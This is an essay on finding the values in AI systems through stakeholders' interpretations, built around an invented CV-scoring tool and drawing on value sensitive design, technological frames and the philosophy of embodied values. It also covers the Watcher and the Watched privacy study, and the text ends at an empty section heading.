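# Identifying the values in AI systems through stakeholders' interpretations

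## What it means to look for values in a technology

A value is something a person or group regards as important, such as privacy, safety or autonomy. Technologies can help or hinder people in getting what they value. To find out which values a technology affects, analysts can read the designers' specifications or study the mechanism. They can also ask the groups around the technology what they think it is, why they think it was introduced and how people use it from day to day, and then infer from the answers what each group cares about. This last approach combines value sensitive design, which accounts for human values throughout the design process, with the study of technological frames, which are the assumptions, expectations and knowledge with which a group understands a technology. It suits AI systems because the firm that sells a system, the staff who work with it and the people it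 assesses may describe the same software very differently.

In an invented case, an insurance company buys a tool that reads CVs and scores each one from 0 to 100. The vendor calls it a fairer way to hire, because it applies the same criteria to everybody and ignores names and photographs. A recruiter at the company, who has 400 applications for a single post, calls it a sorting aid. It ranks them, and she reads the top forty and decides whom to interview. One of the applicants spent three years caring for a parent. He knows from the job advertisement that the company screens applications automatically, so when the recruiter sends him a two-line rejection the next morning, he concludes that a machine rejected him because of the gap in his employment. He has never seen the tool or his score.

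Friedman, Kahn and Borning, in *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, define a value as what a person or group considers important in life, with examples including friendship, good science, clean air and morning tea. By that standard, the recruiter's wish to make the decision herself, the applicant's wish for a fair hearing and the insurer's wish to spend less on hiring are all values. The Value Sensitive Design Lab's current working definition, in *About VSD*, adds a focus on ethics and morality, which would make the insurer's wish marginal but not quite exclude it.

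Something people value does not necessarily deserve to be valued. Friedman and colleagues warn that facts do not logically entail values. According to the Public Sphere Project's *value sensitive design*, the approach treats justice, dignity and human welfare as having moral standing whether or not a particular group upholds them. If every recruiter in the company were content to reject people with gaps in their employment, that would be evidence of what recruiters value, but it would not make the practice just.

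A held value is one that a stakeholder has, and an ascribed value is one that a stakeholder takes a system to serve or threaten. The vendor thinks the CV tool serves fairness, the applicant thinks it threatens fairness, and the recruiter thinks it saves her time without affecting her autonomy. Held and ascribed values can differ. The vendor's staff might advertise fairness but care mostly about sales. A stakeholder can also be wrong about what a system does and still hold the value. If the tool ignored employment gaps and the applicant simply ranked forty-first, he would be wrong about the tool but would still want a fair hearing. An embodied value is one that a system was designed to serve and that its proper use furthers because of that design. Neither the applicant's opinion nor the vendor's can settle whether fairness is an embodied value of the tool.

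The recruiter is a direct stakeholder because she uses the system, while the applicant is an indirect stakeholder because it affects him although he does not use it. Friedman and colleagues count anyone who interacts with a system or its output as a direct stakeholder, so an applicant who logged in to a portal and read his own score would also be one. One person can belong to both groups, as the recruiter would if she applied for a job at another firm that used the same tool. The category of indirect stakeholders is needed because designers tend to forget the people in it. Friedman and colleagues give the example of computerised medical records, whose designers often had insurers, hospitals, doctors and nurses in mind and paid too little attention to patients' privacy.

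Real recruiters talk much like the invented one. In *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 recruiting professionals in the United States who had used generative AI in hiring, between September and December 2025. The recruiters believed that they kept final authority. But the software helped define job qualifications, write interview rubrics and summarise conversations with candidates, so it shaped what they based their decisions on. When a recruiter says that the decision is hers, this is decent evidence that she cares about being the one who decides, but much weaker evidence about who or what steers the decision. The interviews show that this pattern occurs, but not how common it is, because they cover only 22 people from one country.

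For the applicant's side there is He, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Value Sensitive Design for Fair Online Recruitment*. They started from 216,441 posts written between 2019 and 2023 on r/jobs, a large online forum for job seekers, picked out those that raised fairness and sorted the complaints into four themes:

- discrimination over personal attributes, including attributes that the law does not protect
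- bias in interactions during hiring
- improper readings of a candidate's qualifications
- the imbalance of power between employers and job seekers

The posts are about hiring in general and seldom about a particular piece of software, so they are better evidence of held values than of ascribed ones. He and colleagues also cite Lavanchy and others, who found that applicants see algorithmic recruitment as less fair even when the outcome favours them. Improving the tool's accuracy might therefore not change an applicant's view of it.

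### Why consult interpretations at all

The people who made a tool and the documents they wrote are a reasonable place to start when asking what it is for, but the documents may not record the assumptions behind it. *Technological Frames* (Orlikowski and Gash, 1993) points out that planners and designers build assumptions into information technology "consciously or implicitly", including assumptions about how people should work and how much autonomy employees should have. They can't document assumptions they didn't notice making. In the invented case, a developer might have used years of continuous employment as a measure of experience because the figure was easy to extract, and no specification would mention carers.

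There may also be no single designer to ask. Hiring tools often combine components from several vendors, and *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) describes how this makes sources of bias hard to isolate. A company that honestly documents its own part of a tool may still be unable to explain the whole tool.

The other reason for consulting interpretations is that people act on them. Anne-Kathrin Klesse, Jonas Görgen and Emanuel de Bellis tested a case close to the CV tool. According to the University of St.Gallen's *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour* (2025), they ran twelve studies with over 13,000 participants and found that people behave differently when AI assesses them. Job applicants who believed that an AI was assessing them stressed their analytical abilities and played down intuition and emotion.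 According to the Rotterdam School of Management, where Klesse works, they did this because they thought analytical abilities would score better. Their belief changed what they submitted, and it would do so even if the system did not reward analytical abilities. The experiments do not show what the applicants valued, though, since someone who stresses analytical abilities to score well may still care a great deal about intuition.

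Interviews also have a weakness, which Orlikowski and Gash acknowledge. People come to take their interpretations of a technology for granted and rarely reflect on them, so users can leave their assumptions unstated, as designers do. If an analyst asks a recruiter what the tool is, the answer will probably be incomplete.

### One bicycle, several meanings

The idea that different groups give one artifact different meanings owes much to *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, by the sociologists Pinch and Bijker (1984). Their main example is the high-wheeled bicycle of the late nineteenth century, later called the penny-farthing. They describe it through "relevant social groups", sets of people who attach the same meanings to an artifact. These groups include riders and manufacturers, but also non-riders such as the "anti-cyclists", some of whom threw stones at riders and pushed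 sticks into their wheels.

Young men with money and nerve rode the Ordinary bicycle for sport and saw it as a fast, virile machine. Women and elderly men saw it mainly as dangerous, because a rider whose front wheel hit a large stone was liable to go over the handlebars. *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research*, a later summary of the case, says more bluntly that women saw the bicycle as something that caught their skirts and threw them, while the young men saw it as a way to impress a lady.

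So far this might amount to no more than a difference of opinion. Pinch and Bijker argue for something stronger, that the meanings shaped the machines. On an Ordinary the pedals turned the front wheel directly, so a rider's speed *v* depended on how fast the wheel turned, *ω*, and on its radius, *r*:

*v* = *ωr*

Legs can only turn so fast, so makers who wanted more speed had to enlarge the wheel. The Rudge Ordinary of 1892 had a front wheel 56 inches across and covered nearly 15 feet with each turn of the pedals. Makers who saw danger as the problem lowered the front wheel or moved the saddle back, which led to models such as the Xtraordinary of 1878 and Lawson's Bicyclette of 1879. Pinch and Bijker conclude that there was a "macho machine" and an "unsafe machine", each of which led to its own series of later designs.

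One can accept the history and still doubt that conclusion. Not all enthusiasts for the Ordinary denied that it was dangerous. Pinch and Bijker quote a former rider who admits that only fairly young and athletic men could manage it. On this reading, the groups more or less agreed about what the bicycle did but disagreed about how much risk of injury its speed was worth. Such a disagreement is useful to anyone looking for values, because people who agree on the facts and still disagree probably care about different things. The CV case is messier because the recruiter and the applicant disagree about what the tool does. Looking at how it computes its scores might bring them closer without changing either one's values.

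Pinch and Bijker also divide people up differently from value sensitive design. They group people by the meaning they share, so they separate women cyclists from other cyclists but would not expect to need a separate group for women who use fluorescent lamps. Value sensitive design starts from a person's relation to the system, as a user or as someone affected by it. The two approaches can produce different groups. All the recruiters whom Surati and colleagues interviewed were users, but only some of them regarded generative AI as a more objective alternative to human judgement. An analyst who treated recruiters as one group would miss this difference.

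### How the method came together

Value sensitive design and the study of technological frames developed separately. Batya Friedman and other computing researchers developed value sensitive design from the 1990s onwards, combining conceptual, empirical and technical investigations. Wanda Orlikowski and Debra Gash were trying to explain why new software so often causes trouble in organisations. In a paper circulated in 1993 and published in a journal in 1994, they drew on social psychology and on Pinch and Bijker to propose that managers, technologists and users can hold different frames. They examined these frames in terms of the nature of the technology, the strategy behind it and its use. This gave analysts a way to record what people take a technology to be, but no procedure for naming the values involved. Value sensitive design had a vocabulary of values but needed a way to identify them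 from stakeholders' understanding of a technology. Christiane Grünloh combined the two approaches in an article published online in 2018, using Swedish physicians' reactions to patients having online access to their medical records.

The practical advice that Friedman and colleagues give runs from stakeholders to the benefits and harms for each group, then to the corresponding values and the conflicts among them. Adding frames puts people's interpretations ahead of the values. Applied to the CV tool, the work goes in this order:

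1. Choose the stakeholders. The recruiters and the applicants belong on the list, and so do the managers who bought the tool. Since almost anybody might count as an indirect stakeholder of something, Friedman and colleagues suggest giving priority to those whom the system affects strongly and to large groups whom it affects somewhat.
2. Gather interpretations. The analyst interviews people, reads what they have written about the tool and keeps their own words where possible. "It sorts the pile" and "it threw me out" are both worth having verbatim.
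3. Sort the interpretations by what they concern: what the tool is, why the company brought it in, and how people use it. The applicant may have a firm view of the company's motives and only a guess about the mechanism.
4. Infer values. When the recruiter insists that she makes the decision, she may be defending her autonomy, which Friedman and colleagues define as the ability to decide, plan and act in pursuit of one's goals. She may equally be thinking of accountability, and of whose name will be on the file if somebody complains.
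5. Check the inference. The analyst can ask her why the decision should be hers, and then ask why again. It is also worth finding out whether she ever opens the forty-first CV, because what people say about their work and what they do can differ.
6. Deal with conflicts. The recruiter wants to save time and the applicant wants somebody to read his CV. Friedman and colleagues advise treating such a conflict as a constraint on the design, and usually not as a choice of one side over the other. The company might, for instance, have a recruiter read a random sample of the low-scoring CVs each week, which would cost some of the time saved and would give a few people like him a reader.

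## When a system can be said to embody a value

The steps above give an analyst a list of values that people hold or ascribe to the CV tool, but they do not establish whether the tool itself embodies any of them. Philosophers of technology disagree about how to decide this, and some deny that an artifact can embody a value at all. The analyst needs some view on the matter, because that view determines what an interview with a recruiter is evidence of.

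Kroes and van de Poel (2014), in *Can technology embody values?*, proposed conditions under which an artifact does embody a value. Their chapter appeared in Kroes and Verbeek's *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts*, a collection of essays on whether the things people make can be good or bad in themselves. On their account an artifact *x* embodies a value *V* if:

1. its designers designed *x* for *V*;
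2. using *x* is conducive to *V*, under appropriate circumstances;
3. *x* is conducive to *V* because its designers designed it for *V*.

A sea dike meets all three conditions. Engineers build dikes to protect people from floods, and the legal norms for dikes rest on safety. A sound dike does protect people, and it does so because of its design. A bread knife does not embody health, because its maker designed it to cut and not to promote health, even though someone who cuts bread with it may be healthier for eating the bread. Van de Poel later made the same point by noting that a bread knife can kill but does not embody killing, because nobody designed it for that. A badly designed pacemaker does not embody the patient's well-being, because the device does not contribute to it, even though its designers had it in mind.

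Kroes and van de Poel restrict the account to things that matter for their own sake, such as safety. They doubt that mere usefulness is a value, since a knife that cuts well gives nobody a reason to cut anything. By this standard, the time the CV tool saves would probably not count as a value, although the recruiter may mention it first.

### Intended, embodied and realized values

An intended value is one that the designers aim at, and a realized value is one that actual use brings about. An embodied value has to be both intended by the designers and realized when people use the artifact properly. The three can differ, since an artifact can embody a value that a particular use does not realize. For example, traffic engineers design speed bumps for safety, and a bump still embodies safety if somebody puts it on a racing circuit to test the drivers' skill, where they will take it as fast as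 they can.

Van de Poel adds embodied values to intended and realized values because of what philosophers call the "wrong kind of reasons" problem. If something is valuable, there is reason to respond to it positively, for instance by using or protecting it, but having a reason to respond this way does not show that the thing is valuable. If I promise to give you a vase tomorrow, I have a reason to guard it tonight, but that reason comes from my promise, not from the vase's value. Van de Poel thinks that intended and realized values both have this problem. Good intentions are a reason to think well of the designers rather than the system, and a good or bad result may be due to luck or misuse. For example, one fatal crash does not show that a self-driving car is unsafe, because the circumstances may have been exceptional.

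People's opinions of the CV tool can also rest on the wrong kind of reason. If the recruiter defends it because her manager chose it, her reason concerns the manager rather than the tool. The vendor's engineers are well placed to say what they intended, but their word is not evidence that the tool achieves it. The applicant can describe what happened to him, but a single rejection is weak evidence of the tool's values. Recruiters who have used the tool for many different posts know more. Kroes and van de Poel suggest that it may be possible to infer an artifact's embodied value from the values it realizes in various contexts. Interviews could contribute to such an inference but would seldom be enough, because few interviewees will know both what the designers intended and how the tool has performed across many users.

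### Systems that have many parts and keep changing

In 2020 van de Poel extended the account to AI systems, which he treats as combinations of people, rules and machines. Older systems of this sort have three building blocks: technical artifacts, human agents and institutions. AI adds artificial agents and technical norms. In the CV case the five could be:

- technical artifacts, such as the screen on which the recruiter reads the scores
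- human agents, including the recruiter and the engineers who maintain the tool
- institutions, meaning rules for people, such as a company rule that a recruiter must look at a CV before rejecting it
- artificial agents, meaning software that acts autonomously, interacts with its surroundings and adapts, as the scoring model would if it went on learning from recruiters' choices
- technical norms, meaning rules in code that govern the artificial agents, such as a block on reading names and photographs

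People can hold values and embed them in things, but van de Poel considers it a category mistake to say that a person embodies a value. Artificial agents can embody values but cannot embed them in anything else, because they have no intentions.

Hardly anyone designs a whole system of this kind from scratch, so he sets a weaker condition for it than for a dike. A system embodies *V* if it is conducive to *V* because of the components that people designed for *V*. "Conducive" here means that *V* comes about when the people and artificial agents in the system follow the relevant rules. The people therefore need not care about *V*. A recruiter who is indifferent to fairness could work in a system that embodies it, as long as following its rules produces fair results. Asking her what matters to her would reveal her own values, so an analyst who wants to learn the system's values would do better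 to ask what the rules require of her and what happens when she follows them.

This makes embodiment fairly easy to achieve. If the company has a rule about reading CVs before rejecting them and every recruiter ignores it, the system may still embody fairness even though no applicant benefits. Kroes and van de Poel saw a similar danger with single artifacts, where designers might succeed in embodying a value only by assuming an eccentric or unrealistic form of proper use, and such a success would hardly matter. If three recruiters tell an analyst that nobody follows the rule, a claim about the system's embodied values would leave out what they reported.

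Artificial agents can also lose values. Van de Poel says that an agent "disembodies" a value if it adapts so that, under normal circumstances, it is no longer conducive to that value. Suppose the vendor shipped a model that ignored gaps in employment, then let it learn from recruiters' choices of whom to interview. If recruiters tended to pass over carers, the model could learn to give carers low scores, even though nobody at the vendor had changed their mind about fairness. Van de Poel proposes to keep monitoring and redesigning such systems, and perhaps to make some technical norms unalterable. In interviews, the analyst should note which version of the tool each person has in mind, since the vendor may be accurately describing what it sold in January while the recruiter is describing what she used in June.

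### Whether people only attribute values to systems

Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio reject the idea that anyone can embed values in AI. They point out that "AI" can mean computational artifacts, such as algorithms, programs and robots, or whole systems that include the people around the software. They argue that code cannot contain a value, because values are social and their meaning shifts over time. People attribute values to a system because of its effects and how it bears on things they care about.

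Johnson and Verdicchio discuss a 2019 study by Lambrecht and Tucker of an explicitly gender-neutral advertisement for jobs in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The advertisement ran on a social network. Each time a user loaded a page, an algorithm held an auction among advertisers, taking into account their bids and a prediction of how likely the user was to click. Fewer women than men saw the advertisement. Lambrecht and Tucker attribute this to firms with products to sell, which prize younger women as an audience and compete harder for them. This makes it more expensive to show women any advertisement, so an employer who bid the same amount for everybody would lose more of the auctions for women. Johnson and Verdicchio conclude that the bias arose from the code together with the advertisers' aims, stereotypes about gender and shopping, and the meaning that people gave to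 the outcome, and was not in the code itself.

This is a good reason not to search the code for a sexist line, but it is a weaker objection to van de Poel than it looks. He also treats AI as a system that includes people and rules, and when he says that a dike embodies safety, he does not mean that the concrete contains it. Johnson and Verdicchio raise a stronger objection with the Iron Dome, Israel's missile defence system, which its designers meant to protect Israeli lives. If Hamas finds a way to get rockets past it, has the system lost the value it embodied? Van de Poel could reply that it still protects lives under normal circumstances, but he would then have to say whether the new tactic counts as normal, which his definition does not settle.

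If Johnson and Verdicchio are right, the applicant who calls the CV tool unfair is attributing a value to it rather than reporting one it contains. He therefore cannot be mistaken about what value it contains, though he can be mistaken about what the tool did. They don't regard such attributions as arbitrary, because people have reasons for them, including the artifact's characteristics. An analyst who accepted their view would ask the applicant which effect he is reacting to and why it matters to him.

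Joseph Pitt, writing in Kroes and Verbeek's collection, defends the neutrality thesis, the view that technological artifacts do not have or contain values. He defines a value as somebody's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which motivates that person to act. His main example is the low overpasses on Long Island. Langdon Winner claimed, in a well-known and disputed story, that the planner Robert Moses kept them low so that buses could not pass under them, which would keep Black residents who relied on public transport away from the beaches. Pitt imagines looking at the drawings for an overpass and asks where the value is. He sees numbers for the height and the depth of the roadbed, but nothing that marks either as racist.

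Pitt's second argument is that even if artifacts did embody values, it would be hopeless to identify which ones, because so many people make so many decisions between the idea and the finished product. People also interpret the same object differently. The football stadium at Virginia Tech may mean prestige to the university's president and the hope of a professional career to a player. Pitt attributes these values to the president and the player, not to the stadium. Stakeholders' interpretations would still be worth studying if he is right, because each is evidence about the person who gave it. That evidence would be stronger if the person acted on the interpretation, since Pitt thinks that endorsing a goal means doing something to bring it about. By that standard, a recruiter who praises fairness but never opens a low-scoring CV gives little evidence of endorsing fairness.

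Boaz Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, replies that a value can be present without being noticeable, and that there are empirical ways to find it. Sometimes the design documents state it, as with a computer-game environment that teaches girls to program, whose documents name autonomy and gender equity as guiding values. Miller compares the stadium to money. A piece of paper is a five-dollar bill because people collectively believe it is, and it remains one even if a few people disagree. Similarly, a shared interpretation could make it a fact that an artifact stands for something, within the limits of its physical form. A university that did not care about football would not have built such a large stadium. On this view, an interpretation that most stakeholders share is better evidence than an idiosyncratic one. This is not much help with the CV tool, because the vendor and the applicant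 share so little.

Miller also proposes a test under which an artifact may be said to embody a value if it performs a value-laden function, needs certain physical features to perform it effectively, and has those features for no other good reason. The last requirement is hard to meet. Dividers on city benches keep homeless people from lying down, but a council can say they also help older people to stand up. Similarly, a vendor can nearly always say that a feature of a model improves its predictions. Miller intends the test only as a sufficient condition, so a tool that fails it may still embody the value.

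In *Technology and Neutrality*, Heyndels (2023) finds these replies to Pitt unconvincing but also rejects neutrality. When Pitt looks at the overpass, he sees bricks, stones and pavement. Heyndels objects that a purely physical description does not describe an artifact as an artifact, because an artifact is something people made in order to do something. Biologists and social scientists identify functions empirically, and analysts can identify an artifact's functions, and so its values, in the same way. This seems to me the better answer because it explains why Pitt would find no value in the drawings however long he studied them. It also gives interviews a clear role, since people who use a tool or have to live with its results can often say what it does, including things its makers never mention.

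### What a system enables people to do

Michael Klenk thinks that artifacts embody values, but that these values should not depend on the designers' intentions. Intentions are hard to recover from the finished object. A designer might have chosen wood because it was cheap, local or pleasant to touch. If intentions counted, two physically identical objects could embody different values merely because the person who copied the design had different aims from its inventor. Klenk also objects that an artifact could not then acquire a new value when people found a new use for it, because its history would stay the same. Van de Poel can answer this last objection because he regards working out a new way to use something, and telling others about it, as a kind of redesign, even if the object itself does not change.

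Klenk's own account uses affordances, the psychologist James Gibson's term for what an object offers someone. A chair affords sitting to a person of suitable height, whether or not anyone sits on it. In Klenk's definition, *x* embodies a value *V* if and only if *x* affords an ability *A* to a set of subjects *S* in conditions *C*, and there is reason to respond positively to *A*. If there is reason to respond negatively, the value is negative. An assault rifle makes it easy to kill, and there is moral reason to oppose that, so the rifle has negative value whatever its designer intended.

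Klenk looks at what an artifact affords to normal users in normal circumstances, because almost any object enables somebody to do almost anything. A determined person could kill with a spoon, for example. He admits that "normal" has no definition independent of people's practical interests. The insurer and the applicant have different interests, so they could disagree about which uses of the CV tool are normal, and therefore disagree again about its value.

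Still, if Klenk is right, users are excellent witnesses to what a tool enables them to do. The recruiter knows that her tool enables her to turn down 360 people without reading what they wrote. Her not mentioning this would not show that the tool lacks the affordance. The applicant is harder to fit into this account because he does not use the tool. Johnson and Verdicchio warn that a focus on affordances draws attention to users and away from others whom a system affects. Klenk could answer that the applicant's interests bear on whether there is reason to welcome what the recruiter can do. An analyst would then need to hear from the applicant to judge this ability, even if the recruiter describes it.

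### Biases that nobody intended

These accounts differ in how they treat harm that nobody meant to cause. Miller describes an HP camera that followed a white woman's face as she moved but not a black man's. Presumably nobody at HP intended this. The CV tool would be a similar case if its developer had overlooked carers.

On van de Poel's 2020 account, neither product embodies a bias, because no designer aimed at one. He discusses a recommender system that steadily contributes to filter bubbles, though nobody intended it to, and concedes that his verdict on it might seem mistaken. He keeps the requirement of intent because without it every bread knife would embody killing. But he adds that once a harm occurs systematically, the designers must design against it. If they do nothing, the system fails to embody the corresponding positive value.

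This assigns responsibility roughly correctly but describes the problem poorly, since a stapler also fails to embody fairness. The problem with the CV tool would be that it regularly disadvantages carers, and van de Poel can only express this by referring to what the tool realizes in use. The original conditions were more permissive. Kroes and van de Poel presented them as sufficient for embodying a value but left open whether they were necessary, so an unintended bias might have qualified on some other ground. Heyndels accepts that unintended harmful functions can make a technology value-laden, and Klenk's account implies the same when the harm arises in normal use.

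Miller thinks the camera reveals its makers' tacit judgements about what their users needed. He says the same of early colour film, which captured light skin better than dark and which laboratories calibrated with a photograph of a white woman. This is plausible for the film, because somebody had to choose the photograph. The camera is weaker evidence of such a judgement, because its makers may instead have carelessly tested it only on people in their office.

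Requiring intent does little damage as long as "embodied" keeps its narrow sense and the analyst records systematic side effects separately, as realized harms. The requirement becomes very damaging if vendors can use it to claim that a tool is fair because nobody designed it to be unfair. The applicant does not know what the developer intended, so his complaint cannot show that the tool embodies unfairness in van de Poel's sense. A hundred similar complaints from people who had spent years caring for relatives would not show this either, but they would be a very good reason to submit pairs of CVs that differed only in the employment gap and compare the scores.

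## Choosing stakeholders and asking about their values

In value sensitive design, comparing the scores of paired CVs is part of a technical investigation. The complaints that would prompt the comparison come from an empirical investigation, and the decision that carers' complaints matter comes from a conceptual one. Friedman, Hendry and Borning (2017), in *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods*, present the three as parts of one process that a design team repeats. They write for people who are building something, but an analyst can use the same investigations to gather evidence about a system that a company has already bought.

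### The three investigations

A conceptual investigation starts from a description of the system and its setting, and from what philosophers and others have written about the values that seem relevant. The analyst works out whom the system might affect, how each group might gain or lose, and which values those gains and losses involve. Some values are easy to identify, such as privacy when a system collects personal information without consent, but it is less obvious that a robot's companionship may involve accountability and identity as well as psychological welfare. The analyst produces a list of stakeholders, with reasons for including them, and a working definition of each value. Friedman and colleagues recommend keeping each definition to a few sentences, because a book-length one gives designers little guidance. For the CV tool, fairness might mean that equally qualified applicants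 have an equal chance of reaching a human reader.

In an empirical investigation, researchers take the list and the definitions to the people concerned. They can use any social science method, including interviews, surveys and experiments. They learn what people value and how they use the system, and often find corrections to the list. If applicants kept complaining that nobody had told them why they were rejected, the definition of fairness above would need revising.

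A technical investigation examines the technology itself, by analysing an existing system or designing a new one. Friedman and co-authors did both with cookies, the small files that websites store on a visitor's computer. They broke informed consent down into disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and agreement. They then checked web browsers from about 1995 to 1999 against these criteria, found that the browsers fell short, and built an add-on for the Mozilla browser to address some of the problems. They could check the browsers without asking anyone's opinion of cookies, although the criteria rested on a view of what consent requires.

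The results of each investigation can lead the analyst back to another. If the paired CVs received the same scores, the applicant would be wrong about why he was rejected, but the analyst would have a reason to go back to the recruiters and ask how they treat gaps in the CVs they read.

### Designers' values, the project's values and everybody else's

Value sensitive design distinguishes designer values, explicitly supported values, and stakeholder values. Designer values are the personal and professional values that developers bring to the work. Explicitly supported values are those a project has publicly agreed to serve, sometimes because a funder required it. An evaluator can later hold the project to them. Stakeholder values are those of the people who use the system or are affected by it.

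Friedman and colleagues illustrate the separation with UrbanSim, a large simulation that planners use to compare policies on land use and transport. The designers leaned towards protecting the environment, but the project had committed to representing the range of views in the community, so the team had to treat economic development even-handedly too. The team scheduled regular design reviews to check that its own preferences were not influencing the software.

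In the CV case, the vendor's advertised fairness is an explicitly supported value. The word "supported" overstates this, because it means only that the vendor announced an aim. In van de Poel's terms, fairness is at most an intended value here, and showing that the tool furthers it would require something like the paired CVs. If a developer at the vendor privately cared far more about predictive accuracy, an analyst who read only the brochure would not know.

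### Finding stakeholders by role

Analysts identify stakeholders by role, so an urban planner who runs UrbanSim at work and lives in the region appears on the list twice. Swedish physicians had a similar double role when patients began reading their records online. Researchers can ask the same person to answer from two roles. In a study of a phone application for monitoring teenagers, Czeskis and colleagues had participants answer first as the parent of a teenager with the application, and then as the parent of a teenager whose friend's parents used it. An analyst could ask the recruiter about the CV tool and then ask her to imagine applying for a job through it.

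Designers can easily miss indirect stakeholders whose connection to the system is not obvious. One team designing a phone application for bus passengers realised through a stakeholder analysis that the application would also affect drivers. Other stakeholders are missing because they have little power. A junior employee may have no say over a system and good reason not to criticise it in front of a manager, so Friedman and colleagues advise making it as safe as possible for such people to contribute. Advocates may have to speak for people who cannot represent themselves. The Value Sensitive Design Lab offers "stakeholder tokens", which, according to *About VSD*, help teams identify excluded groups as well as direct and indirect stakeholders.

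The insurer's files would miss some of the people the CV tool affects, such as someone who read that the company screened applications automatically, expected to fail and never applied. Applicants still hoping for a job would probably be polite about the tool if the insurer arranged their interviews with an analyst, so the analyst would do better to find them through a job centre or a carers' organisation. Friedman and colleagues also ask teams to explain why they left certain groups out. The explanation is useful because it shows whether the team could not reach a group or thought the tool did not affect it.

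### What to ask, and what to do with the answers

A value-oriented interview usually begins by asking for a judgement and then for the reason behind it. The interviewer has a set of prepared questions but can follow up anything the participant brings up. For the CV tool, the questions might include:

- "Is it all right or not all right that the tool ranks applicants before anybody reads their CVs? Why?"
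- "Some people like the scores because every applicant faces the same criteria. Others dislike them because nobody hears an applicant's explanation. Is your view closer to one of these? Why?"
- "Would it be all right for the company to keep an applicant's score for a month? For five years? What if it shared the score with other employers?"
- "Suppose a recruiter had rejected your CV after looking at it for ten seconds. Would that be better, worse or the same?"

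The question about keeping scores varies one thing at a time to find where a person starts to object. The question about ten seconds would help distinguish a dislike of machines from a wish for a proper reading.

Asking "why" more than once can change which value an answer seems to express. Friedman and colleagues imagine an older person who does not mind relatives knowing that visitors have come, but does not want them to know who the visitors are. This suggests a conflict between reassuring the family and keeping some control over information. When asked why again, the person mentions a new friend and says it is none of the family's business, which points more clearly to privacy. The survey says it is usually better to ask about a particular situation than to rely on questions such as "What is privacy?", because people have many concepts they cannot readily describe.

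Interviewers can also ask for a story. Woelfer and colleagues asked homeless young people to write one about how a mobile phone could help keep a homeless person safe. One young man wrote that phones did not keep people safe, because someone who called the police about a crime might "get beat up later for snitching". The researchers had asked how phones could help, which is good evidence that they did not lead him to this answer.

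To compare many interviews, researchers write a coding manual, a set of categories with a label, a definition and usually up to three sample answers for each. A manual for the CV study might have a category called "being heard", which it would define as an appeal to the applicant's chance to explain himself, with the example "Nobody asked me why I'd stopped working." One answer can receive several codes. A second person then codes some of the interviews independently, and the researchers measure agreement with a statistic such as Cohen's kappa:

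*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the proportion of answers on which the coders agree and *p*ₑ is the proportion on which they would agree by chance. If they agreed on 90% of answers and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa would be 0.8. A high kappa means that two people can apply the manual in the same way, though its categories could still be badly chosen.

### The Watcher and the Watched

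One early study used nearly all of this. In *The Watcher and the Watched*, Friedman, Kahn and colleagues (2006) asked whether a screen could give office workers some of the benefits of a real view. They mounted a high-definition camera on a university building in the United States, pointed it at a plaza with a fountain, and showed the live picture on a 50-inch screen that covered an office window. They considered the people crossing the plaza, who appeared on the screen, as well as the office workers, whereas a conventional user study would have considered only the office workers.

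They surveyed 750 of these passers-by and asked how they felt about the camera before mentioning privacy. On the forms, they told a third of the people that nobody recorded the picture, told another third that somebody did, and did not specify for the rest. Of those told that somebody recorded it, 28% thought the display violated their privacy, compared with 22% and 20% of the other two groups. The groups' other answers hardly differed, so the researchers combined them.

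Overall, 22% of people saw a violation of privacy. The researchers then described seven places where the screen might be, from an office in the same building to millions of homes around the world, and 55% objected to at least one. Most of the increase came from the more distant places, since only 24% objected to a screen in an office with a window in the same building. An analyst who asked only about the existing screen would have missed much of what people cared about.

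A larger audience did not always draw more objections. Among the 294 people whose answers depended on where the screen was, 80% objected to a screen in one apartment half a mile away, but only 66% objected to screens in thousands of homes in the city. One interviewee found a lone watcher nearby creepier than one in Tokyo, who could not come to the plaza. Friedman and colleagues also suggest that a larger audience would include more people who could help in an emergency.

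For the second part of the study, the researchers interviewed 120 people for about 20 minutes each, in four groups of 15 men and 15 women. One group, "the Watched", was made up of people in the plaza. Another sat in the office in front of the working screen. The other two sat in the same office and had to imagine the screen, one group with the real window and the other with a closed curtain. The table shows the percentage of each of the first two groups who said that various uses were not all right.

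| Use of the live picture | Men watching | Women watching | Men in the plaza | Women in the plaza |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office with a window, same building | 0 | 27 | 27 | 33 |
| One apartment nearby | 0 | 53 | 21 | 47 |
| Thousands of local homes | 7 | 47 | 27 | 50 |
| Millions of homes worldwide | 0 | 47 | 40 | 50 |
| Recording the picture | 53 | 79 | 60 | 93 |

Across the seven places, men in front of the screen objected less than men in the plaza (*p* = .014) and less than women in front of the screen (*p* = .002). Women answered about the same in both positions. Men who only imagined the screen answered much like men in the plaza, and objected significantly more than men who had it in front of them. People who are only told about a system may therefore judge it differently from people who have experienced it. Recruiters who have used the CV tool for six months, for example, may see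 less wrong with it than recruiters who have only heard about it, so researchers can't substitute one group's answers for the other's.

The researchers developed their coding manual from half of the interviews and applied it to all of them. A second coder coded 24 interviews, and agreement between the coders (kappa) was .92 for judgements and .82 for reasons. People who accepted the display mostly appealed to personal interest, social expectations or how the technology worked. Those who objected mentioned informed consent most often, in 38% of objections on average, against 29% for privacy. The two groups also seemed to see the screen differently. People likened it to an existing technology, such as a window, in 17% of acceptances and 5% of objections, and saw it as extending what people could normally see or do in 14% of acceptances and 27% of objections. There were too few answers in each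 category for a statistical test, so these percentages are only suggestive.

Friedman and colleagues think that women felt more vulnerable, especially to physical and psychological harm such as stalking, and still had this concern when they were the ones watching. The coded reasons only weakly support this. When women watching the screen objected, they mentioned informed consent in 61% of cases, psychological welfare in 8% and physical welfare in none. They may have had stalking in mind without saying so, or they may simply have thought people should know about the camera.

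Each cell of the table represents 15 people, so one person's answer changes a figure by about seven percentage points, and the similarity between the two groups of women could easily be partly due to chance. Ninety per cent of the interviewees were between 18 and 25. The researchers also accept that asking about privacy may have led people to express more concern about it than they otherwise would have. This affects the overall percentages more than the comparison between men and women, because both groups answered the same questions.

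### Universal values and the researcher's voice

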